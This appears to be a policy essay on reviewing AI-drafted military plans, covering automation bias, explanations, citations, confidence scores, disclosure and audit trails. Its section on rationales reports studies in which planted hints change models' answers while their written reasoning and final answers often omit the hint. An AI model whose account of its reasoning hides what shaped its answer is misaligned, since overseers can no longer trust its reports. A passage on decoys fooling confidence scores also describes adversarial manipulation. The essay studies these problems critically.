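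Cukor's figures are impressions, not measurements, but they can illustrate how a staff might use the time that software saves. Suppose a target file took 100 hours, 97 of them for gathering information, and software cuts the gathering to 17. The staff could still spend 100 hours on each file and raise the analysis from 3 hours to 83. Or it could keep the analysis at 3 hours and produce five files in the same time, giving each target no more thought than before.

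The public figures for Maven look more like the second. In the exercises, a hundredth of the people matched the old cell's performance, and GZERO Media reports that LLMs raised daily capacity from 1,000 targets to 5,000. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour, but cites no before-and-after error rates. Manson told Hendrix that nobody could judge whether the military vets targets adequately unless it disclosed how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target.

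There is little evidence from the field. Shabibi's investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (2026), found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. According to Manson, the first algorithms there flickered on and off so distractingly that analysts soon stopped using them. Somalia therefore gives little guidance on current software, but it is a reason to ask for results before accepting that faster analysis improves judgement.

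### What better review costs

A command can change how people review outputs as well as how many people review them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the advice with an explanation did, but they did not eliminate that reliance. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

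Forming their own judgment first also led the West Point cadets to reject most of the right advice along with the wrong. A commander can't draft a whole plan before reading one, but he could take two minutes to write down what he expects to find in it, such as the bridge's load limit, the latest report from the far bank and the civilian buildings near the mortars. Checking the plan against that list would show him that the clinic was missing.

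Some staffs assign a person to argue against the favoured plan. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups in which someone really disagreed with groups in which someone played the part, and found that real disagreement stimulated thought better. People apparently discount an objection if they know the speaker has to make it. An LLM can also play the part. Chiang and colleagues (2024) had one argue against another AI's recommendation in front of a group, and found signs that the group relied on the recommendation more appropriately without much extra work. But an LLM given only the same forty reports cannot raise a clinic that none of them mentions. A dissenter with separate sources is more useful, but the role takes up an officer's time.

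A second reviewer who reads the same draft may add nothing, as with Skitka's pairs of students, so the second officer, too, should start from the engineers' and patrol reports. This may take several times as long as reviewing the draft alone.

Seeded errors deal with a different problem, people's tendency to miss things that rarely occur. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Airport security software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people to keep finding rare ones afterwards. People improved because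 they became more willing to report a target, which also leads to more false alarms.

A command could mix false outputs into its reviewers' normal work in the same way. If each reviewer received four a shift and spent five minutes on each, 25 shifts would yield 100 results for about eight hours of work. If a reviewer caught 60, the estimated catch rate would be 60 per cent, give or take ten points. In targeting, the danger is that a fictional target the reviewer misses could reach a weapon. The software would have to remove each one as soon as the reviewer responds, and many commanders would reasonably prefer to run such tests only in exercises.

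Training has produced mixed results. Some of Skitka's 144 students learned about automation bias before the flight task. They followed fewer wrong instructions but missed no fewer events when the monitor gave no alert. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse with flawed advice. Seeing an aid fail may work better than being warned that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants see the aid fail during practice, and those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly. A unit could do this with little extra work by training on real mistakes from its own platform, if someone has kept a record of them.

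All these measures take time, so it makes sense to concentrate them where a mistake would do the most harm. Lång and colleagues (2023) tested a similar approach in breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. They randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which an AI scored each scan for risk, with one radiologist reading most scans and two reading the riskiest. The AI-supported procedure required 44 per cent fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the normal procedure. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the sorting alone does not explain the improvement.

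In the earlier illustration, 500 person-hours would give 1,000 targets half an hour each. If 800 of them were clear military sites and got ten minutes, the other 200 could have an hour and fifty minutes each. But if the software decides which targets are simple, a house it has mistaken for a barracks will get only ten minutes. It would be safer to sort targets by fixed criteria, such as the distance to the nearest home or school on a separately maintained map, and whether anyone has observed the site recently. The brigade could divide its review of the draft in the same way, giving a fuel estimate one glance and the mortar position an independent check.

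### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may gradually lose the ability to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. But a drop of that size within months is a reason for other professions to measure whether their own members' unaided performance declines after they start using AI.

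Older research on pilots may be more relevant to staff work. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Reviewing a plan consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking.

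Defense One reports similar early findings on LLMs. Researchers at Wharton found that users spent less and less time scrutinising answers and sometimes relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A commander can reverse this decline in effort more easily than a loss of ability. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, told Defense One that staffs must remain able to critique AI output. The outlet found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep its users sharp or monitoring AI's effects on them.

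The obvious remedy is to practice without the tool. A brigade might plan one exercise in five by hand, which would take longer but would also produce an independent plan to compare with the model's. Junior officers probably need this practice most. The Polish doctors had learned to find growths before they started using AI, but a lieutenant who has only ever corrected an LLM's drafts may never learn to build an estimate from forty reports. In ten years, he could be the operations officer who reviews such drafts.

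## Do explanations, sources and confidence scores help a reviewer judge an output?

A lieutenant who has never built an estimate from forty reports can judge the model's estimate only by what the software shows with it. The software can show a written rationale, the sources for each claim, and a confidence score. Any of these may mislead him. The rationale may not describe what produced the answer, the source may not support the claim, and statements marked "90 per cent" may be right only half the time. Even accurate information doesn't help if he still accepts as many wrong answers as he would without it.

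### Where a rationale comes from

Suppose the planner asks the model why it recommends crossing the bridge from the west. The model writes its reply as it writes any other text, by predicting how such a reply would read. The reply will probably mention cover and gradients, because human planners mention them. This procedure does not check those reasons against the calculations that led to the recommendation. The model may actually have recommended the west because the planner's request mentioned that the colonel liked that side.

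Some newer LLMs, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps become part of the model's input, so they can influence the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards. But the colonel's preference can also influence the answer without appearing in the steps.

Researchers can plant a hint in a question to test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with publicly available parameters, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed this answer was correct, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Hints given in words led the models to switch to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written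 reasoning acknowledged the hint.

Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4 per cent of the time when it was a stolen answer key, 53.9 per cent when it came from the professor and 35.5 per cent when it was their own supposed earlier answer. The lower rate for the professor is a concern for a headquarters, where prompts are more likely to include a senior officer's opinion than a stolen answer key.

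These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6 per cent. Young's test follows *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8 per cent, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Even at that rate, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left out the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the hint had changed the answer.

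*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An officer whom the colonel's remark has nudged westwards may still list the arguments that convinced him, but a reviewer also needs to know about the remark. Researchers at the model developers now report that stated reasoning helps to reveal problems but can leave out what shaped an answer.

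The reviewer may not see the full reasoning anyway. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead. Young searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts, but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A word search is crude and short answers naturally leave things out, but a planner copies the answer into the commander's brief, not the reasoning.

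### More persuaded, but no better informed

Rationales could still be useful if they helped readers spot bad answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law school admission test questions. An AI about as accurate as the participants recommended an answer and gave its confidence, and some participants also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, the AI alone got 84 per cent right and people alone got 82 per cent. Together they got 89 per cent right without explanations and 88 per cent with them.

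Despite those similar totals, explaining the recommended answer for the beer reviews and the law school questions made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations for the law school questions, which most resemble a staff paper, were one or two sentences of argument that a researcher wrote for both the right and wrong options. For the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, but most people could already see those mistakes for themselves.

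Longer explanations also make people more confident in an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely an LLM's answer was to be right. In one set of experiments, participants were more confident after long explanations, typically of 60 to 115 words, than after short ones of about 30, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 54 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a bare statement of about nine words and 50 per cent for guessing. A commander may likewise find a three-page draft more convincing than a half-page one just because it is longer.

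### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations have often failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with an AI that suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and this route ran through a wall when the suggested exit was wrong.

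Participants accepted fewer wrong exits when the route was highlighted in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, but highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", did not help, since participants had to trace them through the maze step by step. Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer paid more, so overreliance seems to be partly a decision about whether checking is worth the effort.

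A planning platform could apply the same principle. If it shows the relevant row of the engineers' table beside the figure of 60 tonnes, the reviewer can check the figure in five seconds. A sentence stating that the figure "reflects the available engineering data" saves him no work. If the platform draws a march route on a map, he may notice that it crosses a river where there is no bridge. He probably would not notice this from a list of grid references.

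Checking was easier with the mazes than it often is, because every wrong route had a visible fault, while a rationale for a wrong load limit may have none. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT explain wrong answers to 12 factual questions. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the explanations did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

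Arguments for and against an answer may help a reviewer who cannot check it at all. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates difficult maths and science problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Their results imply that participants accepted about 53 per cent of the wrong answers without an explanation, 58 per cent with an argument for the answer, and 47 per cent with arguments for and against it.

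Palod and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who read the model's full reasoning judged the same share of answers correctly as those who read the two-sided version, 60.4 per cent, though they accepted more answers of both kinds. Each group had 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so the difference between 53 and 47 per cent on those answers could easily be chance. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also suggests making the case for and against a claim, but warns that this may reduce overreliance without eliminating it. Asking for both sides is worth doing even on weak evidence because it takes little effort.

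### From a question to a cited passage

A source can make checking much cheaper if it takes the reviewer straight to the evidence. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a system designed to do this for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, who identify radars and antennas by comparing photographs with a technical manual. The system works without an internet connection, because the analysts may not send classified material to an outside service. It answers a question in five steps:

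1. Beforehand, the software cuts the manual into overlapping passages of 1,024 tokens and removes exact duplicates.
2. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores each list with the document's title and page number.
3. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the 20 passages closest to it.
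4. A second model compares the question with each of the 20 in more detail and passes on the best five at most.
5. The language model receives these passages, with instructions to rely on them and name its sources, and writes an answer.

The third step measures closeness by cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *d*:

similarity = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / (√Σᵢ *q*ᵢ² × √Σᵢ *d*ᵢ²)

The score is near 1 when the two lists have similar patterns and near 0 when they have little in common. It measures whether a passage is about the right subject, so a false statement about a bridge can score as high as a true one. The last step is even weaker, because the model writes both the claim and the citation, and only an instruction connects them.

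Dantas and colleagues write that their system's design ensures that every answer is traceable to doctrine, but their pilot did not test this. Four analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions using the manual alone. Three got all ten right and one got eight, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. The system got eight right in 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it also had to write the justification a reviewer would need, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst's 15. A smaller model's score fell from seven to five when it had to justify its answers.

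The pilot therefore shows that such a system can run offline on modest hardware. It doesn't show whether the system helps analysts, because they have not yet used it in a trial, or whether its citations are accurate, because nobody counted how often the cited passages supported the answers. Dantas and colleagues plan to have the analysts use it next, and to add automatic checks of answers against the manual.

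### What a citation can hide

The bridge plan could cite page 2 of the engineers' report for a limit of 60 tonnes when that page gives 40. A reviewer who checks only that the report exists and is about the right bridge will miss the error. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found answers frequently contained unsupported statements and inaccurate sources. A platform can make such errors easier to catch by displaying the cited sentence next to the claim.

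A citation can also support the claim but be out of date, as with the eleven-day-old patrol report. The Brazilian system discards its stored search results when someone uploads a new version of a manual, which is sensible for doctrine as long as someone uploads it. For patrol reports, the platform would have to record when the patrol looked at the far bank, as well as when someone filed or forwarded the report.

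Several citations may go back to one observation, as the 15,000 items about the suspected house might. If a patrol's report is wrong one time in five, three patrols that looked independently would all be wrong less than one time in a hundred. But if brigade, division and an intelligence digest all repeat the same patrol's report, all three citations will be wrong one time in five. Removing exact duplicates, as the Brazilian system does, would not catch a report that someone had reworded. Intelligence services made this mistake long before LLMs. Nearly all American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants before the 2003 invasion came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

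If the software passes on only the five top-ranked passages and the clinic is mentioned only in the sixth, the draft will omit the clinic even if every citation is correct.

### Do readers open the sources?

Kim and colleagues gave each of 308 people eight of 12 difficult questions, with answers supposedly from an LLM. They varied whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources or both.

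| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Only sources without an explanation clearly helped with both kinds of answer. They reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, but adding an explanation cancelled most of that gain. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. When a wrong answer had no sources, 65 per cent of participants would have asked one if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28 per cent if it did.

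Even with sources alone, participants accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so officers working in their own field should do better. But participants clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time, and officers in a hurry may not click more often.

People seem to look at evidence more when it is easy to access. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which 64 per cent of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and some participants used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. Much of the difference is probably because participants were asked to check the model's answers and were given short passages instead of links to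 whole web pages.

### What "90 per cent" means

A confidence score could help a reviewer decide which claims to check first. Suppose a model marks 50 statements "90 per cent" and another 50 "60 per cent". If 45 of the statements marked 90 are right, and 30 of those marked 60, the model is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Now suppose the command moves to a new region, where only 35 and 25 are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

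ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.15

The scores are off by 15 percentage points on average. A reviewer who skips every statement marked 90 would have missed 5 errors before the move and would miss 15 after it.

Even calibrated scores can be useless. In the original region, the model could have marked all 100 statements "75 per cent" and been perfectly calibrated, since 75 were right, but the reviewer would not have known which statements to check. To be useful, the scores also have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

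In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. When people read the models' ordinary explanations and made their own estimates, they rated a right answer above a wrong one only about 59 to 60 per cent of the time. The explanations therefore failed to convey much of the information in the internal probabilities.

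Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the effect of matching the wording to those probabilities, so that a doubtful answer began with "I am not sure". People's confidence then tracked the models' accuracy better, but their own answers did not improve, probably because most of them knew too little about the subjects. A staff officer can make better use of such a warning because he can look up the load limit.

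The probabilities in these experiments applied to multiple-choice letters and very short answers, but a three-page plan has no single probability of being right. The model could instead output a confidence level in words or figures, but research that Steyvers and colleagues cite found this less accurate than the model's internal probabilities, which most products do not show users.

### Confidence in new or deceptive conditions

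Engineers can correct badly calibrated scores by comparing them with cases whose answers they know. Bansal and colleagues did this before showing participants the scores of the AI that judged reviews. The correction works only if new cases resemble the old ones. Early in a war, a command may have few confirmed answers about how the enemy hides its vehicles or words its messages, so the system's scores may still be calibrated to the last exercise.

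An enemy can also exploit the scores. Suppose a system marks certain vehicles as missile launchers with 90 per cent confidence, and in exercises 90 out of every 100 such vehicles were launchers. The enemy then adds 100 decoys to a group of 100 such vehicles, and the system's sensors cannot tell the decoys from launchers. Only 90 of the 200 vehicles are now launchers, or 45 per cent, but the screen still shows 90 per cent. A better model would help only if it also received information that distinguished decoys from launchers, such as heat from an engine.

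The same can happen with text. If the enemy hides on the far bank while a patrol watches it, the patrol will honestly report that the bank is clear. The model can summarise the report correctly, cite it and give the summary a high confidence score, even though the enemy is still there. The score may fairly measure how well the summary matches the report, but the commander is likely to read it as the chance that the bank is clear.

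Some participants in Bansal and colleagues' study followed a simple rule, and one reported accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85 per cent. That was reasonable for beer reviews, because nobody was trying to fool the AI. In war, a staff that uses such a rule will give the least scrutiny to the decoys that the AI most confidently mistakes for real targets.

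## What do disclosure of AI use and audit trails make possible?

The officer who drafts a plan can see any sources and confidence scores the software displays. The commander usually gets a one-page brief without them, and may not know that a model wrote any of it. With disclosure, the brief includes some of this information. An audit trail keeps a fuller record for anyone who later has to work out what happened.

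### Who needs to know

| Recipient | What they could do with the information |
|---|---|
| Commander | Ask who checked a paragraph before relying on it; avoid counting two briefs from one model as independent support |
| Legal adviser | Ask whether a person verified the target, and from what evidence |
| Ally | Have its own analysts check a claim; avoid sending the same claim back as confirmation |
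| Legislature | Question the officials who signed a report; decide whether to pay for more testing |
| Public | Press for an inquiry or a change in the rules, usually after the event |

Commanders and lawyers can act on a disclosure of AI use before a strike, but they have little time to read it. Allies may depend on the disclosure even more. A German officer who receives an American summary through NATO may not have access to the reports behind it, so he has to judge the summary by the information in the disclosure.

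### What a useful label contains

The label "AI-assisted" could mean that a model corrected the spelling or that it wrote the whole assessment of the enemy. The label also becomes less useful as more people use AI. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon counted 80,000 users of commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million, about 43 per cent of its personnel, in June 2026.

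A useful label would cover the task, the model, the sources and the human checks. For the bridge plan, it might read: "The planning model, version 12, drafted the paragraph on the enemy from nine patrol reports. Only one report covers the far bank, and it is eleven days old. Captain Reyes checked the load limit against the engineers' report. Nobody has compared the paragraph on the enemy with the patrol reports."

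If testers later find that version 12 of the model misreads abbreviations, the staff can use the recorded version number to trace every plan written with that version.

A file's label is lost when people copy sentences out of the file. The planner pastes the paragraph about the enemy into the commander's brief, the operations officer cuts it to one line, and division headquarters copies "far bank clear" into its own summary. By then the claim has no label or date. An officer who rewords every sentence of a model's draft may also honestly consider it his own work, even though the model chose which reports to mention. A label that describes what the model did avoids arguments about how much of the text is still the model's.

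Armed forces could partly solve this problem by treating a note on AI use like a classification marking. American staffs already mark each paragraph of a classified document with its classification, and they are supposed to keep the marking when they copy the paragraph elsewhere. Software can also hide a watermark in text by steering the model towards certain words in a pattern that a detector recognises. But rewording weakens the pattern, and a watermark would show at most that a model produced the words, not how old the patrol report was.

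### Machine-generated intelligence

The imagery agency NGA labels some of its products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Edwards (2026), in *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*, dates the practice to 2025. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label includes a matrix that distinguishes products a machine distributed from images a machine analysed. Software fills in the label from information about the product, so analysts don't have to remember to add it. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said commanders, the defense secretary and the president should know when no human has touched a product, so that they can ask further questions.

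This is much better than "AI-assisted" because the reader learns which steps a machine carried out. Outsiders can't tell how much more the label contains, since NGA would not release the template or its full wording. A reader would also want to know how often the model is wrong about this kind of image. NGA accredits image models and describes each one on a standard "model card". It had accredited two models by May 2025, according to Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. If the label gave the card's number, a targeting cell could look the model up.

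Whitworth also said that a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and safe navigation. A product that no human has touched has not had that check, so the label helps a targeting cell only if the cell then checks the product itself. There is no public evidence on how often that happens. NGA designed the label with images in mind, which are easier to check than paragraphs.

The agency has said little about the label since. Bredenkamp (2026), Whitworth's successor, describes to Congress in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* how analysts use AI to detect objects and distribute intelligence, but does not mention labelling. The statement is a short case for NGA's budget, so the omission doesn't suggest that the practice has ended. A month later, she announced a plan for an "AI first" agency, and the plan would cover "maturing AI governance", according to Breaking Defense's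 *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026).

### Reports to Congress

Pentagon officials have been open about using AI to write reports to Congress, which required about 1,400 of them in 2020. Emil Michael said a model could draft an annual report in five hours, a job that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil told him the result was its best report in five years. He did not identify the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier ones.

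In the remarks that Rogelberg quotes, neither official mentioned telling Congress which reports a model had drafted, and the Pentagon did not respond to her questions. So there is no public evidence that these reports carried a label, though some may have. A legislator would mainly want to know how the staff used the time it saved. The staff could spend 40 hours checking the draft against the original papers and still finish the report in less than a quarter of the old time, but if it did no checking, Congress might be relying on unchecked figures.

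Jacobs's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require every Pentagon report or briefing to Congress to disclose whether generative AI helped to prepare it and, if so, how. The explanation of how AI was used is the useful part, but the amendment does not define what it must include, so "AI assisted with drafting" might be enough to comply. The amendment would not cover briefs to commanders. Jacobs proposed it for the annual defence bill, which the House passed by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. The Senate had voted against opening debate on its own version a week earlier and had taken no further step by early August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

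### What disclosure does to trust

Staff may hide their use of AI if admitting it makes colleagues trust them less. Schilke and Reimann (2025) report in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that he had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less.

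*The transparency dilemma* reports that disclosing AI use reduced participants' trust in the user, regardless of how the disclosure was worded or whether it was mandatory. Trust fell less, but still fell, among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a lack of legitimacy, because people see AI use as a departure from how the work ought to be done. If they are right, the loss should be smaller in a headquarters where everyone is expected to use a model, such as the office that requires staff to run each product through AI. It may also be smaller because commanders know their officers better than investors know the author of an advertisement. But nobody appears to have run the experiment with a military staff, and Schilke and Reimann don't know whether the loss will shrink as AI becomes more common.

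A bigger difficulty in applying these results is that the experiments measured trust in the person who used AI, while a commander needs to reject faulty paragraphs and accept sound ones. Suppose he would normally accept 90 per cent of sound paragraphs and 80 per cent of faulty ones. If a label reduced both by 18 per cent, he would accept about 74 per cent and 66 per cent. He would stop more errors but also lose more good advice, and he would be no better at telling them apart. A note that nobody has checked the paragraph on the enemy should lower his trust in that paragraph alone, where some loss of trust is warranted. The finding that physicians reasoned better when they saw cues about the likely accuracy of ChatGPT's advice gives some support to such specific warnings.

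Detailed disclosure of AI use may reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which studied the level of detail in news articles' disclosures of AI use, found a trade-off between readers' desire for transparency and their trust in the articles, though some disclosures did not reduce trust at all. A newspaper may lose subscribers when trust falls, whereas a commander who asks more questions takes up only some of the staff's time.

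Concealment carries a risk too. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the researchers write that later exposure seems to erode trust even more than disclosure. Suppose disclosure costs an officer 18 points of trust and exposure would cost 30, an invented figure. If *p* is the chance of exposure, hiding AI use costs less on average when:

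*p* × 30 < 18, or *p* < 0.6

An officer who thinks he has less than a 60 per cent chance of being found out therefore has a reason not to disclose his use of AI. A system that records every request makes exposure more likely, and automatic labels like NGA's remove the choice. Neither would detect an officer who reads a model's answer on one system and retypes it on another.

### One decision on record

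Suppose the brigade followed the draft bridge plan, and a 55-tonne vehicle cracked the bridge at dawn. A record of the decision might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 02:14. "Draft a plan to secure the bridge and get heavy vehicles across from the west by dawn" |
| Documents retrieved | 40 reports with their dates, including the engineers' report (limit 40 tonnes) and a patrol report eleven days old |
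| Model and settings | Version 12, installed last week; temperature 0.7; the platform's standing instructions |
| Output shown | The three-page draft, with a load limit of 60 tonnes |
| Edits | Planner corrected two place names |
| Time spent | Operations officer had the draft open for 4 minutes; did not open the engineers' report on the platform |
| Approver and reasons | Operations officer, 02:31: "Meets intent". Commander, 02:50: no reason entered |

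An investigator could find the source of the wrong load limit in minutes. The engineers wrote 40, the search found their report, the draft had 60, and nobody changed the figure afterwards, so the model introduced the error. The request also shows that the planner had already chosen the western approach, so the draft's recommendation of that approach was not independent support for it.

The clinic's omission would take longer to explain. If one of the forty reports mentions the clinic, the model left it out. If none does, the investigator would need to know what else was in the document store that night. A list of retrieved documents doesn't show what the search missed, so the brigade would also have to keep a dated copy of the store's index.

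The record doesn't show why the model wrote 60, and any reasoning the model gave might not describe the real cause. It also doesn't show whether the operations officer read the load limit during those four minutes or was on the telephone. If he called the engineers and they gave him the wrong figure, the platform would have no trace of the call.

Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* proposes a shorter record. An officer ranked lieutenant colonel or higher, or a civilian equivalent, would approve each output before it is used in crisis or strategic planning. A log would keep the prompt, the output and a brief justification. With only those three entries, the investigator would find 60 tonnes in the output but could not tell whether the error came from the engineers, the search or the model.

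Solomon also wants a central, encrypted log of all LLM-generated military content, with each output timestamped, linked to a supervising person and kept for at least five years. Reviewing the records would be harder than storing them. If 100,000 Maven users each made 20 requests a day, and each record took up 100 kilobytes, five years of records would fill about 365 terabytes. NGA alone kept more than 290,000 terabytes in Amazon's cloud in 2025, according to Whitworth. Reviewing just one record in 10,000, at 15 minutes each, would take 50 hours of work a day. A central log would also put every command's questions in one place, so a spy could learn a great deal from a single breach.

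### What a record can't settle

An audit trail would not have kept the vehicle off the bridge. It can prevent harm only if someone looks at the record while there is still time to act. For example, the platform could alert a duty officer when an approver accepts a three-page plan in under a minute, or when a draft relies on a patrol report more than a week old. Each alert takes some of the officer's attention, so a command could use only a few such rules.

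Rerunning the model may not reproduce the error. If it gives 60 tonnes in three runs out of ten, as in the earlier example, an investigator who repeats the request five times has about a one in six chance of never seeing 60, and might then wrongly conclude that someone had altered the record. Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee a match either, because tiny rounding differences between computers can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. A hundred reruns would show how often the model makes the error, to within about nine percentage points, but they require the same version of the model. Now that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude, an investigator studying a decision from the spring would need an archived copy or Anthropic's help.

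Timestamps and click logs are better evidence that a review was careless than that it was careful. An officer who approves a forty-page file after four seconds can't have read it, but one who had the file open for half an hour may not have read it either. The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" would have left a complete record of his approvals, but that record would not have shown what he thought about any of them. Requiring a written reason helps a little, until busy officers start pasting "meets intent" into every box.

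Even so, a record made at the time is more reliable than memory. The pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared in the simulator believed their own accounts, and investigators who relied on interviews would have believed them too.

### Do records change behaviour?

Solomon argues that operators may act recklessly if they can blame the machine, and that tying each output to a named approver would prevent this. The evidence that this works is mixed. In Skitka's study, students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy. Washington's police department randomly gave body cameras to about half of some 2,200 officers, and those officers used force and drew complaints about as often as the rest. Police work differs greatly from reviewing a plan, but both results would make sense if people respond more to expecting to be questioned than to being recorded.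 If so, a log that nobody reads would deter very little.

Solomon would also hold the approver legally and ethically responsible for the outcome, which is open to Green's objection that reviewers are blamed for errors they could not have found. Officers who expect to be blamed may avoid the recorded platform or keep quiet about mistakes.

The case for learning from records is stronger if people can report errors safely. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation get some protection from penalties. The system has produced many safety warnings, but the reports can't show how common each problem is, because more reports may mean more errors or more willingness to admit them.

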